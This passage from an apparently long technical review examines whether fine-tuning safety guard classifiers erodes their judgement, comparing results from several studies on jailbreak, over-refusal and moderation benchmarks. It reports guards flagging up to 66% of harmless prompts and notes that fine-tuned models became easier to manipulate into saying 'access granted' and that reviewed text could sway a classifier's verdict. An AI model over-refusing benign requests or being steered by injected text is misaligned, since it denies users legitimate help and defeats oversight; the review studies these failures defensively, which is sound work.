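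The researchers used three answer formats. With a classification head, a new output layer scores the prompt as safe or unsafe. With a generated verdict, the decoder writes "safe" or "unsafe" through its existing output layer. The third format adds a one-sentence reason after the verdict. The encoder cannot write text, so it used only the classification head. The researchers trained each combination 15 times with different random seeds, but the models that wrote reasons had nine usable runs. Every run used the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0.

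The encoder's balanced accuracy on familiar prompts was 84.6% with full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA, using learning rates taken from earlier work. The researchers had decided in advance to call the methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference fell between -2 and +2 percentage points. The interval ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so the result was inconclusive.

They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. LoRA was much more sensitive to the rate. Cutting the rate to a quarter raised LoRA's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.9%, but raised full fine-tuning's by only 0.2 points. When they retrained both at their best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equivalent. Full fine-tuning had evidently led at first because LoRA's learning rate was too high. The researchers did not repeat this search on the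 decoder.

Freezing the weights with LoRA did not visibly protect performance on unfamiliar data. At the original learning rates, the LoRA encoder scored 63.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 69.6% for the fully fine-tuned encoder, and it flagged more harmless prompts. The retrained encoders have only in-distribution scores, so a better learning rate might have closed this gap too.

Results on unfamiliar data also varied far more between runs. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 0.4 to 2.0 points for in-distribution accuracy, but 9 to 20 points for the share of harmless prompts flagged. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the training method.

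### Small fine-tuned models against a larger prompted one

Alderete and colleagues compared these models with a prompted model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct. The first three columns of figures in the table give balanced accuracy. The last two give the share of prompts flagged in OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic ones. All figures are percentages and are for the original learning rates.

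| Model and format | Training | Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless flagged | Toxic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, head | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
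| Decoder, verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Every fine-tuned model beat the 8B model's written verdicts on familiar prompts. But the two weakest scored just below the 78.9% that the 8B model reached when the researchers read its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" directly. The 8B model's score also depends on the wording of its instructions. Allowing for that, only the fully fine-tuned encoder's 7.8-point lead was large enough for the study to detect reliably.

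On WildJailbreak the order reversed, and the fine-tuned models trailed by 8 to 23 points. They also flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The 8B model flagged 2% to 3% of them and still caught 95% of the toxic prompts. Results on ToxicChat were mixed.

### Why a new threshold would not close the gap

For the models with a classification head, ROC-AUC shows whether the false alarms come from a badly placed threshold or from poor ranking. (The models that write their verdicts gave no score to rank by.)

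| Test | Prompted 8B | Encoder, full | Encoder, LoRA | Decoder, full | Decoder, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.896 | 0.871 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.653 |
| Forum prompts | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.820 |

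The small models ranked familiar prompts at least as well as the 8B model, but ranked prompts worse on all three unfamiliar safety tests. On WildJailbreak, the LoRA decoder scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Changing the threshold would not change this ranking. When the researchers set the best encoder's threshold to catch as many toxic OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model, the encoder flagged 30% of the harmless ones, while the 8B model flagged 2.65%. The worst of the four flagged 87%. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, the best encoder flagged 20% and the 8B model flagged 5%.

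The forum prompts are an exception, but they are labelled by whether they are jailbreak templates, not by whether they are harmful. About a third of them also appear in the Aegis 2.0 training data. The small models may have learned to treat the form of a jailbreak as a sign of harm. This would cause false alarms on WildJailbreak's rewritten harmless requests.

The models' response to capital letters was further evidence that they depended on surface form. Writing whole prompts in capitals changes neither the request nor the rule, but it lowered accuracy on the familiar test by 8 to 23 points. The accuracy of the fully fine-tuned decoder with a head fell from 80.8% to 57.6%.

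### Why this is not a measure of erosion

The fine-tuned models do better than the 8B model on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar prompts, but fine-tuning may not have eroded their judgement. The 8B model is about twenty times larger, comes from a different model family and may have been pretrained on the test sets. Any of these differences could explain its lead on unfamiliar prompts. The Ettin models also showed almost no judgement before fine-tuning, so there was little to erode.

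The models also read different amounts of each prompt. Models with a head read up to 256 tokens, models that write their verdict read up to 128, and the 8B model read up to 211. In WildJailbreak, 81% of the harmful adversarial prompts are longer than 128 tokens and 19% are longer than 256. Truncation could therefore have lowered some of the small models' scores, but the models with heads scored below the 8B model despite their higher token limit.

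A direct test would be to fine-tune the 8B model on the same Aegis prompts. If its ROC-AUC on WildJailbreak then fell below 0.903, size could not be the reason. Ettin models also come in matched pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, so testing them would show how the result changes with size.

### Duplicate prompts in Aegis 2.0

Before training, Alderete and colleagues checked the released Aegis 2.0 files and found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows had a prompt that was also in the training set. Of those, 34 had a different label in the training set. They removed all 219, along with another 36 rows whose text is withheld in the release, which left 1,709.

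Leaving the duplicates in would probably not have raised scores much, because their labels are so inconsistent. A model that had memorised the training labels would get 185 of the 219 duplicates right, or 84%, which is about what the best encoder scored on the remaining prompts. But the test would then have measured memory as well as judgement.

Repetition within the training data may have mattered more. One training file contains 5,000 rows that repeat 3,363 unsafe prompts from the main file, each with a newly generated refusal. For a classifier that takes only prompts as input, these rows are just extra copies. They raise the unsafe share of the training data from 50.7% to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the test set. This increase may have made the models more likely to flag harmless prompts, but it would not readily explain why they also ranked unfamiliar prompts poorly.

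### Giving a reason after the verdict

Alderete and colleagues showed the 8B model each training prompt with its human label and asked it to justify the label in one sentence. They then trained the decoder to write the verdict followed by that sentence. Because the verdict comes first, the reason cannot change it when the model is in use. Any benefit must come from training on the reasons.

With LoRA, adding reasons raised in-distribution accuracy by 4.0 points, from 78.7% to 82.7%. Part of this gain may come from a badly chosen learning rate for the model without reasons. Halving that rate raised its score by 1.7 points, which reduces the gain from reasons to 2.3 points. With full fine-tuning, adding reasons raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance in this study.

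The gains on unfamiliar data were much larger. WildJailbreak accuracy rose by 13 points with LoRA and by 11 points with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models flagged fell from 66% to 29%. The models also caught more of the toxic prompts, so they were not simply flagging less.

To find out why reasons helped, the researchers replaced them with other text and trained the LoRA decoder again. The figures are percentages.

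| Text after the verdict in training | In-distribution accuracy | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 29.1 |

Adding length alone, with a fixed sentence, did not improve accuracy. Training on reasons taken from other prompts, however, kept 42% to 60% of the in-distribution gain and removed more than half of the excess false alarms. The model quickly memorised the fixed sentence, but it could not predict the mismatched reasons and kept making errors on them throughout training. Those continuing errors may have helped, although the experiment doesn't show how.

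The rest of the gain depended on pairing each prompt with the right reason. The 8B model that did so much better on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench also wrote the reasons, so the small decoder may have learned some of the larger model's judgement from its explanations. Training the decoder on reasons from another source would help test this.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models reason before giving a verdict, so the reasoning can change the verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this at Apple by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning. They used the model's probability for "Unsafe" as its score, with or without reasoning first.

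Reasoning raised the tuned model's average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at a threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe items, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

The cause was overconfidence. In one example, an untuned Llama model first gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. Suppose a test contains 1,000 safe prompts and limits false alarms to 1%, or ten prompts. If reasoning pushes 30 safe prompts to a score of 0.999, the threshold must be above 0.999, and the system misses every unsafe prompt that scores 0.999 or less. Recall at this strict threshold can therefore be very low even when most verdicts are right at the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

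Chegini and colleagues also tested the model before fine-tuning, so we can compare its results before and after at the same false positive rate. The table gives recall in per cent with the false positive rate limited to 5%. The training data came from the first four collections but not the last four.

| Test | Reasoning: untuned | Reasoning: tuned | No reasoning: untuned | No reasoning: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
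| ToxicChat, prompts | 65.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 85.9 |
| Aegis, prompts | 60.8 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 61.6 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 71.2 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| WildGuard, answers | 40.3 | 45.2 | 35.5 | 37.4 |
| BeaverTails, answers | 57.6 | 36.7 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 63.4 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 74.9 |
| SafeRLHF, answers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| HarmBench, answers | 35.9 | 0.4 | 42.1 | 52.7 |
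| XSTest, answers | 80.8 | 2.6 | 94.9 | 89.7 |

With reasoning, fine-tuning raised recall on four of the five familiar tests and lowered it on all four unfamiliar ones. Erosion would produce this pattern, and a misplaced threshold cannot explain it, because both versions had the same limit on false alarms. Without reasoning, fine-tuning raised recall on three of the four unfamiliar tests. Recall fell on the fourth, XSTest, but that test seems to have only 78 unsafe answers, so the fall amounts to about four of them.

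The loss may have as much to do with the task as with unfamiliar data. Three of the four unfamiliar tests ask the model to judge a chatbot's answer, and so does BeaverTails, the only familiar test on which recall fell. The model kept some ability to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, since its ROC-AUC on HarmBench was 0.71 with reasoning. But it rated so many harmless answers as almost certainly harmful that keeping false alarms within the low limit meant missing the harmful ones.

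Reasoning also lowered recall at strict limits in models without safety fine-tuning. The drop was smaller in the untuned version of the same Llama model, where recall at the 1% limit fell from 31.8% to 29.5%. Averaging that model's scores with and without reasoning brought recall back to 31.9%, about the same as without reasoning.

### Further training on unrelated data

A company may want to adapt a finished guard model to its own field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) imitated this by using LoRA to train three released guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, with three passes through the data.

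They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and sorted the replies by keyword search into refusals, harmful compliance and unclear cases. They also measured how well the guard's internal features separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The separation score in the table is the distance between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups.

| Guard | Alpaca training | Refusals | Unclear replies | Separation score |
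|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | Before | 85% | 15% | 0.68 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | After | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Before | 5% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | After | 15% | 75% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | Before | 35% | 65% | 0.97 |
| WildGuard 7B | After | 5% | 90% | 1.01 |

Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 prompts before it was trained on harmless data and none afterwards, when none of its replies were usable as a verdict. Hossain and colleagues conclude that this training destroyed the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They suggest that guards are especially fragile because they store this distinction in only a few directions of their internal features.

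However, the keyword search is a poor test of judgement, because a guard model's job is to output a label, not to refuse. Llama Guard 3 is a working classifier, yet it gave unclear replies to 90% of the prompts before any further training, so the search was evidently missing its normal verdicts. Its refusals even rose after training. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, so a guard may stop giving verdicts even if it can still recognise harm.

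This seems to have happened to WildGuard. It refused far less often after training, but its internal features separated the two kinds of prompt about as well as before. An output layer trained on those features might have recovered much of its judgement.

Granite Guardian's separation score of zero may be the result of a numerical failure during training or measurement. The distance between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one was also exactly zero, as was the similarity between old and new features. These values would result if every internal feature had become zero. Light training on ordinary text would not normally make a model represent all prompts identically. The score could also mean that the model lost its judgement as well as its answer format. Repeating the run and checking the raw features would show which explanation is right.

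The researchers also reported that WildGuard's "attack success rate" rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after Alpaca training. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each attack had succeeded. If Llama Guard 3 was judging text that WildGuard wrote, the rise means that WildGuard wrote harmful replies more often, not that it recognised fewer harmful prompts.

Granite Guardian's refusal rate stayed at 75% when training penalised changes to the features that separated harmful from harmless prompts. The collapse was therefore avoidable, but the penalty could have preserved the answer format, the judgement or both, so this result fits either explanation. A clearer test would use each guard's normal instructions, include harmless prompts, and compare the guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" before and after training.

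### Further training on safety examples

*UniGuard* reports a much milder result. Its developers trained the 600-million-parameter Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, each presented in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Besides the usual training on labels, they rewarded the model for giving different forms of the same case similar internal features, and penalised it for unjustified confidence.

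On eight standard tests of prompts and answers, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points, and no score fell by more than about one point. Six of these tests come from the same datasets as the 1,000 training cases, which would have helped the guard keep its scores on them. But F1 changed just as little on the other two, falling by 0.7 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset and rising by 0.1 on SafeRLHF.

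Meanwhile, F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4 on logs of AI agents, from 4.3 to 64.8 on a test of policy violations by agents, and from 56.7 to 74.9 on DynaBench, the test of companies' own rules. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same cases, without the two additions, produced about 70% of the average gain, so most of the improvement came from varied safety examples rather than the special training method. The developers do not claim that the improvement extends to entirely new kinds of harm.

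The contrast with Granite Guardian suggests that the content of further training matters more than whether a guard is trained again. UniGuard's model continued to train on safety classification, while the other guards trained on Alpaca examples, which taught them a different task. The guards and the tests also differed, so the two studies cannot show how much of the contrast came from the training data.

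### Freezing the old parts

Developers can also protect what a guard has learned by no longer training the parts that learned it. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose RouteGuard, which has five small experts, one each for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads the conversation and chooses which experts should examine it. The system combines their findings and passes the conversation as safe if the router chooses no experts or the chosen experts find no violation. To cover a new threat, developers train one new expert, freeze the old ones and update the router.

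The researchers compared this with training a single guard on the five areas one after another. The single guards became worse at identifying the type of harm as training progressed, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. But the comparison favoured RouteGuard, because its router trained on a 20% sample from every area, including earlier ones, while the single guards apparently didn't retrain on earlier data. Giving them the same sample would show how much of the benefit came from freezing the experts.

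Mo and colleagues also tested systems trained on all five areas at once. They relabelled data from nine collections under one policy and kept two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, out of training. The table gives F1 in per cent for detecting unsafe conversations and for naming the category of harm.

| System | Familiar: unsafe | Familiar: category | Unfamiliar: unsafe | Unfamiliar: category |
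|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, tuned further | 91.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned further | 90.5 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 28.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, tuned further | 90.9 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 24.5 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 30.4 |

RouteGuard, whose router and experts Mo and colleagues built from Qwen3Guard, beat only Qwen3Guard by a wide margin. Separating the tasks may therefore have prevented a loss that a single Qwen3Guard model suffered. But the tuned Llama Guard, also a single model, detected unfamiliar unsafe conversations about as well as RouteGuard.

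Qwen3Guard's score of 36.9 is surprisingly low for a model already trained as a guard. In the *UniGuard* experiments, a much smaller Qwen3Guard with no further training scored 74.7 on ToxicChat and 78.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Further tuning may have eroded the larger guard's judgement, even though all the new data concerned safety. The relabelling could also explain part of the difference, because it changed which answers counted as correct. Mo and colleagues tested the untuned guards only on the familiar data, where Qwen3Guard-8B scored 80.2 for detecting unsafe conversations, so we can't measure erosion by comparing scores on unfamiliar data before and after tuning.

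## Which remedies does the evidence support?

The best-supported remedies change a guard model's training data. Tests on guard models show that training on varied policies, languages and harms improves their performance on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning a model to read whatever policy it is given also seems safe, since OpenAI's two such models beat their base models on all three classification tests that OpenAI published. Averaging a model's old and new weights works well on images, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on a guard model. Detectors trained only on acceptable text score highly on some tests, but most of those tests could not reveal the detectors' main weakness.

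### Averaging the old and new weights

If fine-tuning adds skill on familiar data and removes some elsewhere, a model halfway between the old one and the new one might keep most of both. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested this idea under the name WiSE-FT. They fine-tuned a model as usual, then averaged every weight with its value before fine-tuning:

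θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

Setting α to 0 gives the old model and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Any value in between gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than either. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing better is known, because it came close to the best result in a range of experiments. A developer can also try several values without retraining, but needs some unfamiliar data to choose between them. In the same study, accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to the best fine-tuning settings.

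They worked mainly with CLIP, an image model that can classify pictures by matching them to captions, without fine-tuning. The table shows its percentage accuracy before and after training a new final layer on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Test | Untuned CLIP | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-V2, a close copy | 70.1 | 75.9 |
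| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| Sketches | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Objects in varied scenes | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 77.2 | 75.3 |

Accuracy rose on the close copy and fell by 2 to 5 points on the other four unfamiliar sets. Only the final layer changed, so this erosion occurred without feature distortion.

Averaging a CLIP model's weights from before and after full fine-tuning raised accuracy on the unfamiliar sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. On six other kinds of unfamiliar data, such as satellite images from new regions, the averaged model was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one, and it lost at most 0.3 points on familiar images.

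The method needs an old model that already does the task reasonably well. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that averaging helped on a dataset where untuned CLIP was already strong, but made results worse on photographs from wildlife cameras, where CLIP was weak. Wortsman and colleagues had gained 6.2 points from averaging on the same wildlife dataset, so the outcome also depends on the set-up. By this logic, averaging would be promising for Gemma-2-2B, which applied the financial policy well before tuning, but not for Llama-3.2-1B, which flagged nearly everything.

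### What a new output layer complicates

Averaging requires an earlier, learned value for every weight, including those in the final layer. CLIP has such values for its final layer, which comes from the captions. A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" through its base model's output layer has them too. A guard with a newly added classification head lacks them because the head's weights started at zero or at random.

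Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning makes predictions worse in the linear example used earlier to explain feature distortion. With α = 0.5, the averaged weights are v = 0.442 and b1 = 0.920. The prediction falls from 1 to 0.41 on the familiar input and from 0.62 to 0.31 on the unfamiliar one, when the right answer is 1 for both. Both predictions get worse because the model had not learned the task before fine-tuning.

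One way round this is to train the head first with the rest of the model frozen, fine-tune from there, and then average the two trained versions. With LoRA, averaging is even simpler. The old weights are W and the new ones are W + BA (with any scaling included in BA), so the average is

(1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA.

A developer could therefore try the method on an existing LoRA guard by scaling down the update LoRA adds to its weights. This would take little compute, but its results on guards are unknown. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) applied the same formula to chat models and found that it reduced the loss of safe behaviour after fine-tuning while keeping performance on the new task. The paper tested the models' responses rather than their ability to classify content.

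### Adding a guard's changes to another model

The closest experiment on guard models adds weights instead of averaging them. In *Guard Vector*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out to build a Korean guard model without training one. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 from those of Llama Guard 3 to isolate the changes made by guard training, then added those changes to a Llama model further trained on Korean text. They left the output layer, word embeddings and normalisation layers out of the addition.

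F1 rose from Llama Guard 3's 82.1% to 91.6% on one Korean test, and from 83.3% to 94.8% on another. The same method raised F1 by 4.6 points in Chinese and 7.3 in Japanese. Some of the gain may come from flagging more content, since the false alarm rate on a set of safe Korean answers rose from 0.9% to 4.6%. The experiment shows a way to extend a guard to another language with few resources, but it doesn't measure erosion, because Lee and colleagues did not test the Korean model before the addition or the new guard in English.

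Ordinary fine-tuning on Korean examples did at least as well on one of the tests. After it, Llama Guard 3 scored 96.3% on the first test and 94.2% on the second.

### Training on partly written answers

The same paper contains a clear case of erosion, and a remedy for it, in a guard that checks answers as the chatbot writes them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their new Korean guard on complete answers, then had it check each answer every 100 characters and counted the answer as unsafe if any check flagged it.

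| Guard | Test 1: complete | Test 1: partial | Test 2: complete | Test 2: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 91.6 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Tuned on complete answers | 98.8 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 71.5 |
| Tuned on partial answers | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Tuning on complete answers raised F1 on complete answers by 3 to 7 percentage points and lowered it on partial ones by 9 to 23. Repeated checks give a guard many chances to raise a false alarm, so a stricter threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Training on partial answers prevented the loss entirely and lowered F1 on complete answers by less than half a point. The developers could do this because they knew what form the unfamiliar data would take.

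### Models that read the policy

A policy-reading model receives the rules together with each item, so a developer can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, fine-tuned from the general models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both reason in writing before giving a verdict. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by giving a model policies to apply and rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

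OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models with the ones they were built from. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Several policies at once: accuracy | Moderation dataset: F1 | ToxicChat: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
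| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |

Safety tuning improved all six scores, including on the strict first test, which counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy supplied. Fine-tuning for safety therefore need not erode a model's judgement. It is less clear how far this applies to truly new rules, because OpenAI wrote or adapted the policies for all three tests and doesn't say whether similar ones appeared in training.

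Tuning left the models' general knowledge in other languages intact. On a test in 14 languages, the smaller model's average rose from 73.5% to 75.6% at medium reasoning effort, and its Swahili score rose from 56.6% to 61.5%. But both models became easier to manipulate on a test where a user tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller model's rate of resisting fell from 63.9% to 51.2%, and the larger one's from 78.0% to 72.8%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, but the result would matter for classification if text under review could manipulate the classifier's verdict.

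Other researchers have found clear limits to giving guards a written policy. *SafePro* (2026) tested two guards on instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Having a policy written for the test helped a lot, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b still classified only 50.5% of the instructions correctly, compared with 10.9% for Qwen3Guard-8B, which uses its own fixed categories. In *SafePyramid* (2026), both gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better with one rule at a time than with a whole policy, which suggests that finding and combining the relevant rules is a large part of the difficulty. However, checking rules separately multiplies the computation needed.

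### When labelled examples are better than a written policy

OpenAI itself says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still classify better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent trained classifier from the AI company Reflection, which takes no policy as input. It learned 14 categories of harm from 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 scored by a larger model, and it returns a score for each category without generating text.

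On Reflection's own benchmark, Iris had an F1 of 88.8% on requests and 89.0% on answers, more than ten points above every guard it was compared with, including gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy-reading models had Iris's policy in their prompts. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best, the general model Qwen3.8-27B, caught 66.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which reasons before its verdict, had almost the same F1 as Iris on requests but caught only 46.6% at that limit. Its scores clustered near 0 and 1, a problem Chegini and colleagues also found in guards that reason first.

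This test favoured Iris, which had trained on the policy that defined the correct answers and whose developers wrote the benchmark. On ten public test sets, after the developers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, Iris scored slightly below the best general reasoning model. Even on its developers' own benchmark, Iris trailed the best other model on requests about chemical weapons (61.1% to 65.6%) and cyberattacks (76.3% to 80.6%).

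Results can reverse when the test data differ from the training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which systems classified records of AI behaviour as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, scored an F1 of 0.834 on validation data but only 0.448 on the competition's test. The team raised the test score to 0.640 by having Claude Sonnet judge whether the user's request was harmful and using a list of patterns in 22 languages to check whether the AI had refused. Combining this method with further prompts to Claude raised the score to 0.660. Claude is a far larger model than XLM-RoBERTa, so the comparison does not measure erosion.

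Splitting the classification question into smaller ones may itself help. *xList-Hate* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that answers a checklist of questions about each post. Fine-tuned models usually ranked posts best on the dataset they had trained on, while the checklist usually kept a larger share of its score on other datasets. But the checklist's score was usually lower to begin with, so it did not always do better on unfamiliar data. After training on one of the datasets, the fine-tuned models scored higher on the others as well.

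### Probes and partly tuned models

A system can also reuse the chatbot's own internal features instead of running a separate guard. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts involved the same kind of harm, but much of their wording was unfamiliar. They included about 4,000 dangerous questions, some disguised in ways absent from training, and 2,500 successful attacks by people hired to break an earlier system.

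The simplest method was a linear probe on the average of the features over all tokens. It did badly because a dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changes the average. A better version scored every token separately and kept a running average, in which each new token counts for half:

average_t = 0.5 × score_t + 0.5 × average_(t−1)

The prompt's score is the highest value the running average reaches. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt has three consecutive tokens that score 1, and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.003, but the running average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875.

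The researchers also retrained only the last layer of the large model, at a learning rate suited to training so few weights. The table compares each method with separate, fully fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes. Compute figures are illustrative percentages of the chatbot's own compute, because Anthropic does not publish the real ones.

| Method | Extra cost | Performed about as well as |
|---|---|---|
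| Probe on the plain average | 0.1 | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6 |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1 | A classifier costing between 2 and 9 |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | A classifier costing between 2 and 9 |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | A classifier costing 25 |

These results make a good case for freezing most of a model to save money, but they are weaker evidence that freezing protects its judgement. The partly tuned models matched fully tuned models on the test prompts despite doing much worse on familiar data. Freezing may explain this, but so could model size, because the fully tuned models in that comparison were smaller. When Cunningham and colleagues fully tuned the large model too, it did slightly better on the test prompts than the version with one retrained layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers made no clear difference. If full fine-tuning had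 badly distorted the features, results should have worsened with more retrained layers.

A probe also depends on the model whose features it takes as input. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated updates to that model by shifting its features while leaving the classifier unchanged. At the largest shift, verdicts given with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. These shifts were artificial. Retraining a probe takes little compute, but a developer has to remember to do it after each update. The choice of layer matters too. Ovalle and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests on a measure of ranking at low false positive rates, and found that they scored 0.770 with features from layer 18 and 0.696 with features from layer 32, the last layer.

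The attackers in Anthropic's experiment worked against other models and classifiers, not directly against the probes, so a determined attacker might fool the probes more easily than the results suggest.

### Learning only what acceptable text looks like

A classifier that never trains on harmful examples cannot become too narrow about harm. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector called T3 on this principle. It works in three steps:

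1. Three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, represent about 40,000 ordinary prompts and instructions.
2. For each new text, T3 measures how closely it sits among its nearest neighbours in that collection, using four related measures for each embedding model.
3. A statistical model of how these measures vary among acceptable texts gives the new text a score. Unusual texts score as unsafe.

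The table shows each system's false positive rate, in per cent, when it must catch 95% of the harmful items. T3 has two versions, and the figures are for the one that usually ranked texts better.

| Harmful items from | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3 | 66.5 |
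| JailbreakBench | 45.4 | 66.9 |
| HarmBench | 58.5 | 36.0 |
| XSTest | 87.6 | 73.8 |

T3 has a very large lead on some tests and none on others. Much of the lead could come from how Ganguly and colleagues built the tests. They took the harmful items from each benchmark but the safe ones from the same collections as T3's training data, so a detector could score well just by recognising where an item came from.

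The researchers also tested T3 on texts in 14 languages, and its performance barely varied. But the safe prompts were in English, so a detector that flagged every foreign text would do just as well. One of MOOD's detectors made a similar mistake with safe conversations in Swahili. A fair test of T3 would include safe texts in each language. T3 also separated harmful examples about code from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but this test left out the benchmark's safe examples on the same subjects. In WildGuardMix, another benchmark, the researchers counted every prompt written in an adversarial style as harmful, even those labelled harmless.

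When safe and harmful texts came from the same source, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, neither T3 nor any other system did better than chance. That test was unusually hard because the preferred answers also contained a lot of toxic text. T3 did catch harmful requests disguised as students' questions, with a false positive rate of 4.4%. It added at most 6% to the time a small model took to generate its answers. Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a model that reasons about borderline cases, which seems a better use for it than blocking text on its own.

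### Where a narrow classifier is enough

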